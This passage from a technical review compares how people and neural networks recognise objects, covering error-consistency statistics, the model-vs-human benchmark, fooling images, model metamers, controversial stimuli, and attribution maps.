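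Cutler and colleagues then tested whether observers use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure. If they do, shading should help most from unusual angles, where the outline is hard to interpret. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% at unusual angles, but at typical angles their accuracy was 95% with or without it. The networks instead gained more at typical angles (12 percentage points) than at unusual ones (eight). The team infers that people use shading to recover structure, whereas networks use it as one more surface cue, which is most useful when it resembles the training photographs.

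The inference about networks is plausible, but a ceiling effect weakens the comparison with humans. People who are already right 95% of the time from typical angles have little room to improve, so their scores would barely change even if shading helped them somewhat at those angles too.

Further training greatly changed the networks' results. After practice on the shaded pictures, ViT named the shape correctly in more than 97% of pictures from either kind of angle, with or without shading. When the team retrained only the final layer, ViT still reached 97.7% with shading and 83.4% with outlines alone. The network therefore already contained much of the information needed to name the shape, but ordinary training had given it too little weight. Baker and colleagues had raised this latency problem in 2018.

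These high scores are weaker evidence of general shape perception because the same 100 objects appeared in training and in testing. A network could learn the particular outlines of ten elephants and ignore whatever texture covered them, so new objects would make a harder test. When ViT was trained only on typical angles, it still recognised 97.2% of the outlines from unusual angles. But an outline from behind is roughly the mirror image of the outline from in front, so these pictures may not have been very new to it.

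*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) provides stronger evidence that networks can match people on three-dimensional shape. It reports that networks trained on sequences of views of the same scenes, together with information about how the viewpoint moved, were the first to equal human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. Training a network to predict across views encourages learning how an object looks from its other side much more than training on single labelled photographs does. The experiments tested judgements about three-dimensional form, so they do not establish that a network trained this way would also rely on that form when choosing between "cat" and "elephant".

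## Comparing humans' and networks' errors image by image

The earlier tests alter an image to isolate a cue, so their results depend on how well the alteration works. Comparing errors requires no guess about which cue matters. Two observers with the same criterion should tend to fail on the same images. But if one observer recognises cats by their outline and another by their fur, the first is likely to fail to recognise a cat curled into a ball, and the second is likely to fail to recognise a hairless cat.

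The psychologist David Green argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus, not just their average response over many. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this idea to neural networks in *Beyond accuracy*.

### Agreement beyond chance

Their measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa (κ) calculated from whether each answer is right or wrong:

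κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach if their errors were independent:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If both observers get 80 of 100 images right, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The table shows how κ depends on the overlap between their errors.

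| Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) proves that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of images on which one would have to copy the other's success or failure, if it answered independently on the rest. A κ of 0.375 is what you would expect if a network copied a person's success or failure on 37.5% of the images.

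### How accuracy limits κ

A model that makes no errors has p₁ = 1, so its expected agreement with a person is the person's accuracy, p₂. Its observed agreement is also p₂, because the two agree exactly where the person is right. The numerator of κ is therefore zero, so κ is 0 if the person makes any mistakes and undefined if the person makes none. A κ of 0 in this case doesn't indicate what criterion the model uses, because the model has no errors to compare with the person's.

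Smaller differences in accuracy also limit κ, even though it corrects for chance, because observed agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Suppose a person is right on 80% of the images and a model on 95%. Even if the person missed every image that the model missed, observed agreement would be 0.85 and expected agreement 0.77, so κ would be only 0.35.

### What agreement on errors can establish

If a network is about as accurate as people but agrees with them much less than they agree with one another, its criterion probably differs from theirs. Even two people with the same criterion will have a κ below 1, because their attention lapses on different images, so the network's agreement with people has to be compared with people's agreement with one another.

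A low κ between a network and people does not identify the cue the network uses. One network might classify cats by fur and another by the contour of an ear, and both could have a κ of 0.1 with people. A high κ does not prove that two observers use the same cue either, because some pictures are hard for almost anyone, whatever they look for. Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, and they give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that produce the same list by different steps.

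The measure also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, κ counts the image as an agreement.

### The first comparisons

*Beyond accuracy* reused the responses of the ten people in the original cue-conflict experiment and compared them with those of 16 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose developers had designed it to resemble the primate visual system. An answer counted as right if it named the shape. These are some of the average values for cue-conflict images:

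| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks' errors resembled one another far more than they resembled people's. CORnet-S behaved almost exactly like ResNet-50, and neither matched people's errors as closely as AlexNet, a 2012 design, did. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

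However, differences in accuracy account for much of the contrast. People named the shape in about 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 in 18%, so κ between them could not have been higher than about 0.12. The observed value, 0.068, is over half of that. On edge drawings, where people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 14%, the limit was about 0.05. The low κ values on these two sets therefore mostly reflect how seldom the networks recognised the shape, which the accuracies already showed. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S both scored 18% on the cue-conflict images, so κ between them could have been as high as 1.

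Silhouettes gave a fairer comparison, since ResNet-50 named 54% of them correctly and people about 75%, which allows a κ of up to 0.55. On silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also agreed more with people. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people and networks were about 96% correct, the more accurate networks agreed less with people. But that comparison used only two people and had few errors to compare.

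The study also tested networks trained on varying amounts of stylised images. As shape bias rose from 21% to 81%, κ with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.068 to 0.195. This is consistent with shape-based decisions leading to human-like errors, but a network that chooses shape more often is also, by definition, more accurate on this test, and so can reach a higher κ.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

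*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public benchmark called *model-vs-human*. It contains 17 sets of altered images and 85,120 responses from 90 people. Twelve of the sets vary the strength or type of a distortion such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. The other five consist of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylised images. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds in a darkened room and chose among 16 categories. Several people saw exactly the same pictures, which κ requires. Earlier data on the twelve distortions did not meet this requirement.

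The team tested 52 models. The best were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people might have done better with more time. Yet no model matched the average κ between people. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but had a low κ with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came closest to people.

On sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were generally more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. On the other 12 sets, where models could exceed human accuracy, higher accuracy did not improve κ. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the maximum possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's and falls as it climbs further above theirs.

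#### Why networks make the same errors

According to the benchmark study, such different networks may fail on the same images because networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, as long as they are flexible enough. If so, two designs trained on ImageNet should agree more than two copies of one design trained on different images. A flexible transformer should also agree with ResNet-50 more than BagNet-9 does, since BagNet-9 can use only patches 9 pixels wide. The table gives κ between the standard ResNet-50 and four other networks.

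| Compared with | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer, same training images | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same training images | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets, although the difference was small for silhouettes in the comparison of training images and for cue conflict in the comparison with BagNet-9. Unequal accuracy probably exaggerates some gaps. For example, a network trained on stylised pictures should recognise many more of them than the standard ResNet-50 does, and this alone would lower κ. Still, the result fits earlier evidence that much of a network's criterion comes from its training images.

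### How many images a reliable score needs

The early studies reported κ for each model without an uncertainty interval. Klein and colleagues calculated intervals by *bootstrapping*. From a set of N images, a program draws N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates κ. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

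The intervals are wide even with hundreds of images. In a simulation with a true κ of 0.5 and 400 images, the interval spanned about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines on model-vs-human. Each condition in that benchmark (one distortion at one strength) has 160 to 640 images. Estimates are also too low when accuracy is near 0 or 100% and there are few images, because in some of the random draws one observer makes no errors, which makes κ zero.

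When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark, its main conclusion held: people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. The ranking of models was less secure, since every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Across bootstrap samples, the average rank correlation with the published order (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. Large differences between models were therefore fairly stable, but small ones were not. The same was true of Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to brains and behaviour. CLIP was in first place on error consistency, but any of the other top ten could have been second. (This analysis relied on simulated responses, because Brain-Score does not store models' answers to individual images.)

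The team also plotted the accuracies behind each comparison in model-vs-human. Two people tended to be closer in accuracy than a person and a model, so the upper limit on κ was generally higher for pairs of people. The gap in κ may therefore overstate the difference in criteria.

As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also point out that choosing images people get right exactly half the time has an advantage, because κ then equals the share of copied results whatever the network's accuracy. A perfect network would still score zero, since it cannot copy any errors.

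### Matching images by human difficulty

Averaging κ over many distortions raises a further problem, because the settings that control them have no common scale. A given amount of blur may barely affect people while the same nominal step in contrast leaves them guessing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore arranged the distortions in model-vs-human by how hard people found them. It first converted each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. It then calculated

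score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. A score of −3 means that the distortion lowered people's performance by three of these standard deviations.

A statistical clustering method divided the conditions into four levels: a reference level with little or no loss, a near level, a far level and an extreme level. At the extreme level people were no better than chance, so the study excluded these conditions when it compared models. If neither a person nor a network can use anything in the image, agreement between them is not evidence about their criteria.

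The study used κ together with *misclassification agreement*, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for images they both got wrong, also corrected for chance. The two measures can differ, as they did at very low contrast, where people largely agreed on which images they could recognise but seldom gave the same wrong answer when they were wrong.

The 31 models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models. To rank them, the study averaged the two measures and divided by the corresponding figure for pairs of people. Vision-language models did well at both levels. Convolutional networks resembled people more than transformers did at the near level but less at the far level, where the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. Overall, no model scored as high as pairs of people did.

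A ranking averaged over all distortion strengths would have hidden this reversal. The study offers two possible explanations for why convolutional networks resembled people under mild distortion. Shape and texture may have indicated the same answer in those images, or people may have been using texture too. κ cannot distinguish these explanations, which involve different human criteria.

Accuracy may also contribute, since the method makes the images equally difficult for people but not for networks. Transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted images, and κ can't get as high when a model is more accurate than people. Comparing the two groups also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the study counts EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers, and the models differ in their training data. Only four people saw each condition.

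### Blurring the network's input

One way to find out why a network's errors differ from people's is to change its input and see whether the errors become more human. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* did this with blur, following up on a result from Imagen, Google's program for generating pictures from text. Priyank Jaini and colleagues had used Imagen as a classifier and found that its errors matched people's with a κ of 0.31 on model-vs-human, the highest then known. They suggested that the reason might be learning to generate images, or the noise used in that training. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

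To test whether the shrinking was enough, the new study blurred the test pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP that does not generate images. The study did not retrain the network, and the people had seen the original pictures.

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
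| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, input shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, input blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring halved the gap between the best previous κ and the human value. As blur increased further, shape bias kept rising, but κ peaked and then fell. Almost all the other models tested showed the same pattern. The team then used gradient descent to find the filter that gave the highest κ. This filter also removed fine detail, and it scored 0.38. Because the team fitted and tested the filter on the same images, this score is closer to an upper limit for such filters than to a fair test.

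The study attributes the effect to the limits of the eye. The *contrast sensitivity function* describes how well people detect stripes of different widths. When people have only 200 milliseconds to look, they are much worse at detecting fine stripes than coarse ones. Filtering the images according to this function gave a κ of 0.365, about the same as the best blur. Part of the mismatch on this benchmark may therefore come from detail that the network received but people could not see in the time they had.

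The blur also lowered the network's accuracy to exactly the human level, but that alone cannot fully explain the rise in κ. If OpenCLIP had lost the same accuracy through random errors, its expected κ would have fallen. The blur must have made the network fail more often on images that people also found hard. Since the weights did not change, it did this by removing cues the network would otherwise have used.

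#### The best possible combination of accuracy and agreement

A perfectly accurate model has a κ of zero, so no model can have the highest score for both accuracy and κ. To find the best possible combinations, the low-pass filtering study rewrote κ as

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

where p is the model's accuracy, q is a person's accuracy and r is the share of images that both get right. In the example with 100 images, this gives 2(0.70 − 0.64) / (1.6 − 1.28) = 0.375, as before.

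Suppose a model gets exactly k images right. This fixes p, so κ depends only on which k images they are. Each image gets a weight that increases with the number of people who got it right, adjusted for each person's accuracy. Choosing the k images with the highest weights maximizes κ. The team repeated this calculation for every k and every condition, then combined the results as the benchmark does.

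The highest possible κ was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. The best attainable κ falls as accuracy rises above that level, reaching zero at 100%. The maximum is well above the average of 0.43 between people because the imaginary model can reproduce the errors that people share without adding random ones. Blurred OpenCLIP is far below the maximum, so models' errors could still become much more human-like.

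### Models that beat people and models that err like them

Athreya and Malladi looked for such models among more recent systems, using 80 of the silhouettes from the original cue-conflict study. People were right 71.9% of the time, and κ between pairs of people averaged 0.489, which the study uses as its human ceiling. It ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs, so people differ considerably in which silhouettes they find hard. The table shows some of the 45 models.

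| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 76.2% | 0.218 |

The ordinary vision transformer and Claude Opus 4.6 had very different κ values, although both were slightly more accurate than people. The limit that accuracy places on κ cannot explain this difference, since their accuracies were almost the same. It doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.7's low κ either, because a model that is right 81% of the time could reach a κ of about 0.74 against a person who is right 72% of the time. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, was less accurate than people, but its errors were much closer to human errors than SigLIP's were.

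Eighty images are far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. Extending their simulation to 80 images gives an interval about 0.45 wide for a single pair of observers. Comparing each model with ten people narrows the interval, but not enough to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is more typical of people than individual people are. Athreya and Malladi describe its result as parity. The models also answered in different ways, with commercial models choosing from a list of names and image encoders such as ResNet-50 using a simple classifier fitted to other silhouettes. That classifier probably helps explain why ResNet-50 was right on 74% of silhouettes here but only 54% in *Beyond accuracy*.

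The study included three more tests of how models group what is in an image. In two of them, the model had to pick the odd one out of three colours or three photographed objects, and Athreya and Malladi compared its choices with people's. In the third, the model had to say how many colours of dots a scatterplot contained. This test had no human answers for individual plots, only an estimate that people can keep track of 6 to 12 colours, and no family of models showed a corresponding limit.

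Models that resembled people on one test often did not on another, with rank correlations between tests of 0.15 to 0.62. Among the image encoders, DINOv2 matched people best on colours and CLIP on objects. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but it matched people's usual choice of the odd object out only 40% of the time, compared with 39% for always picking the same position.

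## Images generated to make people and networks disagree

Accurate classifiers make few errors on ordinary photographs, so such photographs seldom reveal a difference in criteria. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network could be more accurate on new photographs from the same sources than one whose criterion is closer to a person's.

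Cue-conflict images break such correlations, but a researcher has to guess in advance which cues to set against each other. Optimisation can find a disagreement without that guess by adjusting the image while the network's weights stay fixed, as in style transfer. Of the two earlier classifiers with inputs s (shape) and t (texture), one used only s and the other only t. To make the shape classifier output "cat" and the texture classifier output "elephant", gradient ascent would raise s and lower t. The result is a cat with elephant skin, even though the objective has no term for shape or texture.

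### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that maximise p(y | x), the probability a network gives to label y for image x. This objective does not require the image to look like y to a person. They tested AlexNet and LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

The main method was an evolutionary algorithm that stored the best image so far for each label. At each step, it picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. The new image replaced the stored one for any label on which it scored higher. One version of the algorithm altered pixels individually, while another altered a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition.

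Both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% on digits within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool by altering pixels individually. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet labels was only about 22%. For 45 labels, though, the program found images resembling television static that scored at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural images.

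Many of the patterned images contained a fragment of the object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Some repeated a fragment many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that such networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's global structure. A network that adds up local evidence would behave this way.

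The static is harder to interpret because AlexNet has to divide its confidence among 1,000 labels, has no "none of these" option, and was not trained in a way that determined how it should classify static. Even after the digit network was given a "fooling image" class and retrained many times, the program could still find new images that fooled it.

### Outlines without texture

A fooling image can use any colour or pattern. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, allowed only a filled outline on a black background. They described the outline as the path of a point in the plane:

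F(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π

The coefficient c₀ sets the position, c₁ and c₋₁ make an ellipse, and the terms with larger k add finer bends. For each pixel, the program calculates how many times the curve winds around it, which is zero outside a simple outline and one inside. The pixel values change smoothly with the coefficients, so gradient descent can adjust the coefficients to minimise

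L = −log p(y | image) + λR

where R is a penalty that stops fine detail from dominating the outline and λ sets its weight.

ResNet-50 gave the outline optimised for "ice bear" a probability of only 1% with K = 5, but 99% with K = 25. The team repeated the search for all 1,000 labels on seven networks. When K exceeded 20, the target label was the top answer more than 96% of the time for most networks and about 90% of the time for a Swin transformer.

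An outline can therefore determine a network's label without any texture. This is compatible with VGG-19's poor results on ordinary silhouettes, because an optimised outline can include whatever bits of contour the network responds to, and a real animal's outline can't. Wang and colleagues describe the outline for "tench" as looking like a fish, and the one for "golden retriever" as more abstract, with details resembling ears and paws. The network may be labelling the second outline by its local shape. Rearranging the outline's parts, as Baker and colleagues did with silhouettes, would help to test this.

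The exact outline of a patch can also affect how confidently a program detects a person in a photograph. In one example, the team placed a white patch over a person. The program's confidence stayed between 93% and 95% when the patch was a rectangle, ellipse, triangle or star, but fell to 16% when the patch had an optimised outline and a similar area.

### Model metamers

In the study of perception, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images that are metamers for a network. They chose a photograph x₀ and a layer of the network, started from white noise x, and used gradient descent on the pixels to minimise

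‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖f(x₀)‖

where f gives the activations of the chosen layer. Later layers receive their information about the image only through this layer, so once its activations match, theirs match too, and the network gives both images the same label. The team kept an image only if the label was the same and the activations matched far better than those of two random photographs.

The two images can differ in any information the network has discarded by that layer. For a classifier that uses only texture, a metamer of a cat image could contain any shape. If people discard the same information when they name objects, they should be able to name the metamer too.

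In the first experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and the metamers of five standard networks into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People recognised fewer of the metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images as well as they recognised the photographs. Results were similar when another 21 people were tested with five networks trained on larger collections.

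A preference for texture does not explain why people find the metamers hard to recognise. Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained on stylised images, which shifts their choices towards shape on cue-conflict images, and the metamers were just as hard to recognise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise. Those from adversarially trained networks were much easier, but their late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

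Some of the noise could come from the search that generates the images. When the team added a penalty for abrupt changes between pixels, people recognised more of an ordinary AlexNet's metamers, but still fewer than they recognised from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalty also weakens the test, because it makes the image look more natural in ways that the network does not require.

#### Whose invariance is unusual?

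Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. In general, the better other networks recognised a network's metamers, the better people did. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to a single trained network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, reporting that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable.

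This can be true even though different networks have very similar errors on altered photographs. Networks may learn similar cues from similar photographs but differ in what they ignore in images very unlike any photograph.

People might also have peculiar invariances, but nobody can check with the same method because it would require a complete record of the activity in a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, because adversarial training and some changes of architecture substantially reduced them in networks.

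### Controversial stimuli

A metamer tests one network at a time. Golan and colleagues generated images to decide between two models. Suppose the aim is for model A to detect a 7 and model B a 3. The program starts from noise and uses gradient ascent to raise the score

c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x) }

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that a 7 is present according to model A. The models rated each digit separately, so they could detect both digits or neither. Because the score is the smallest of the four terms, all of them have to be high. If they are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.6, which is below the 0.75 that the team treated as sufficient. A person cannot agree with both models about such an image, so every human answer is evidence against at least one of them.

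The first experiment compared nine models of digit recognition. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The second experiment compared seven models on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Sixty people were split into two groups, and each group rated its own set of 420 controversial images along with 60 ordinary ones. A model's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

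When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, people usually recognised neither target in the image, which is evidence against both models. For digits, the model that best predicted people's ratings was Analysis by Synthesis, which learns how images of each digit vary and chooses the digit that best accounts for the picture. For CIFAR-10, it was the Joint Energy Model, which learns the distribution of images as well as their labels. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also involve modelling how images arise, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker, because the Joint Energy Model was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks when only the controversial images were counted. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

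Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of judgement. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used sets of faces whose similarity six models disagreed about, and compared the models with people's judgements. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits close to the boundary between two labels to study how people differ. The study then fitted its models to human responses and used them to make images intended to shift people's decisions.

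#### Controversial images that contain objects

If people see nothing in an image, they cannot say which of two labels is better. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched only among the outputs of BigGAN, a program that had learned to generate ImageNet-like pictures. An evolutionary algorithm varied BigGAN's inputs to minimise

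L = −log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x)

where a and b are the labels intended for models A and B. The models were four adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The 1,008 resulting images all contained something like an object. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image by choosing between the two labels, such as "lion" and "race car".

The four networks matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's answers, while the majority view of the other participants matched at least 85%. The networks' average was bound to be about 50%, because every answer had to match exactly one of the two competing networks, but the experiment does show that no network scored much higher than the others. Reznik and colleagues point out that a network with human-like category boundaries could have scored about 86%, with its rivals scoring less. Even on images that all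 ten people labelled alike, no network did clearly better than chance.

A fairer estimate of the gap comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Among these 17, the networks that were more resistant to adversarial attacks did not agree with people more often.

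### Do people share some of this sensitivity?

Nguyen and colleagues had called their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested such claims in eight experiments with about 1,800 people. Most participants had to guess what label a machine had given each image. When people saw 48 fooling images and chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants chose AlexNet's label more often than chance. The result was similar when the researchers instead asked participants "What is this?".

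The 88% figure is the share of participants who beat chance and doesn't show how far above chance they scored. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant had matched the network on only about five of the 48 images. The original method would have counted about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network.

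Dujmović and colleagues then showed 200 people ten of the images with four labels each. The network had labelled one image, which contained an orange curve, "volcano" with over 99% confidence when all 1,000 labels were available. For this image, half the participants saw alternative labels that also fitted the curve, such as "table lamp" and "missile", and the other half saw random alternatives.

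*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested people on photographs with tiny alterations. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of a photograph, each altered to push networks towards a different wrong label. They were asked, with no time limit, which copy looked more like a cat, for example. The smallest alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 levels out of 255.

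The table compares the sizes of these effects. The last column corrects for guessing in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

| What people chose between | Chance | Agreement with the networks | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 48% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 23% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 8% |
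| Ten fooling images: four labels, three of them random | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Ten fooling images: four labels that fit the image | 25% | 28.5% | 5% |
| Two copies of a photograph with tiny alterations | 50% | 52% | 4% |

People's agreement with the network on the same ten images fell from 33% to 5% when the alternative labels were plausible. People could evidently rule out labels that did not fit a colour or curve in the image, but they could seldom pick the network's label from plausible ones. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, people matched them to the networks' labels no better than chance.

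Zhou and Firestone reasonably point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A standard classifier's output can't show this difference, so its label for a fooling image may mean only that the label fits better than the others. That would explain why the network assigns a label at all, but not why "volcano" fits so much better than "table lamp" for the network and only slightly better for people.

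On the altered photographs, a network that had played no part in making the alterations made the intended choice 85.3% of the time. After the same correction, the figure was 71% for the network and 4% for people. The human effect is statistically reliable and grows with larger alterations. Some such patterns predict labels in natural images, so people could be expected to respond to them a little. But people made relatively few mistakes when asked to name what was in photographs altered by up to 16 levels, so the alterations influenced some of their forced choices without replacing their recognition criterion.

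*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small image changes can also strongly alter which category people see, if the changes are designed with adversarially trained networks. Changes designed with ordinary networks did not have this effect. Adversarially trained networks therefore share some important sensitivities with people, although Reznik and colleagues found that these networks' category boundaries differ from people's.

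### What generated images show about photographs

Generated images can prove that a network does not need what people need to recognise an object, but they cannot show how often the difference matters, because the program that generates them searches for disagreement. In Reznik and colleagues' study, each of the four networks agreed with people about 50% of the time on images generated to target it, but 65 to 72% of the time on images generated to target the other networks.

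Of these generated images, metamers have the closest connection to photographs, because the network's later layers receive the same activations from both. Whatever those layers use to label a photograph of a cat is also present in its metamer, although people cannot recognise the cat there. The earlier layers may still have produced the photograph's activations by responding to the cat's shape. Noise that produces the same activations hardly ever occurs among real images, so training did not push the network to distinguish it from a cat.

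The model that best predicts people's judgments of generated images may not be the best predictor for natural ones. In Golan and colleagues' experiments, Analysis by Synthesis predicted people's ratings best overall but did worse than standard classifiers on ordinary digits. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was a standard VGG-16 first trained on ImageNet, not the Joint Energy Model.

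Metamers also do not predict which networks will classify unfamiliar pictures well. Feather and colleagues compared 26 models on two common tests that use distorted or unusual images, such as silhouettes and line drawings. They found no significant correlation between how well people recognised a model's metamers and how accurate the model was on either test (−0.16 and −0.17).

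## Tracing a decision to image regions and internal features

Researchers use attribution maps and studies of a network's internal activity to work backwards from a single decision, such as labelling a particular photograph "cat". Metamers don't explain why the network made that decision.

### How to compute an attribution map

An attribution map divides the network's score for one label among the pixels of the image. A simple method, *gradient times input*, gives pixel i the relevance

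Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's value and f is the score. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, with the weights held fixed. The same formula works for the two-weight classifier. With weights (0.1, 0.3), an ordinary cat (s = 1, t = 3) scores 1, of which shape contributes 0.1 and texture 0.9. For the cat with elephant skin, the contributions are 0.1 and −0.9, so texture overrules shape.

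*Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides the score one layer at a time, starting from the output. A unit k with relevance Rₖ passes it back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

where aⱼ is the activity of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k. If unit k has relevance 2 and receives inputs of 3 and 1 from two units, they get 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, until it reaches the pixels. In a ReLU network whose units have no constant offsets, this basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. Practical versions modify it to reduce noise, for instance by adding a small number to the denominator.

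### The horse classifier that used a source tag

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to small movements its questioners made without noticing. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) uses the name for classifiers that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

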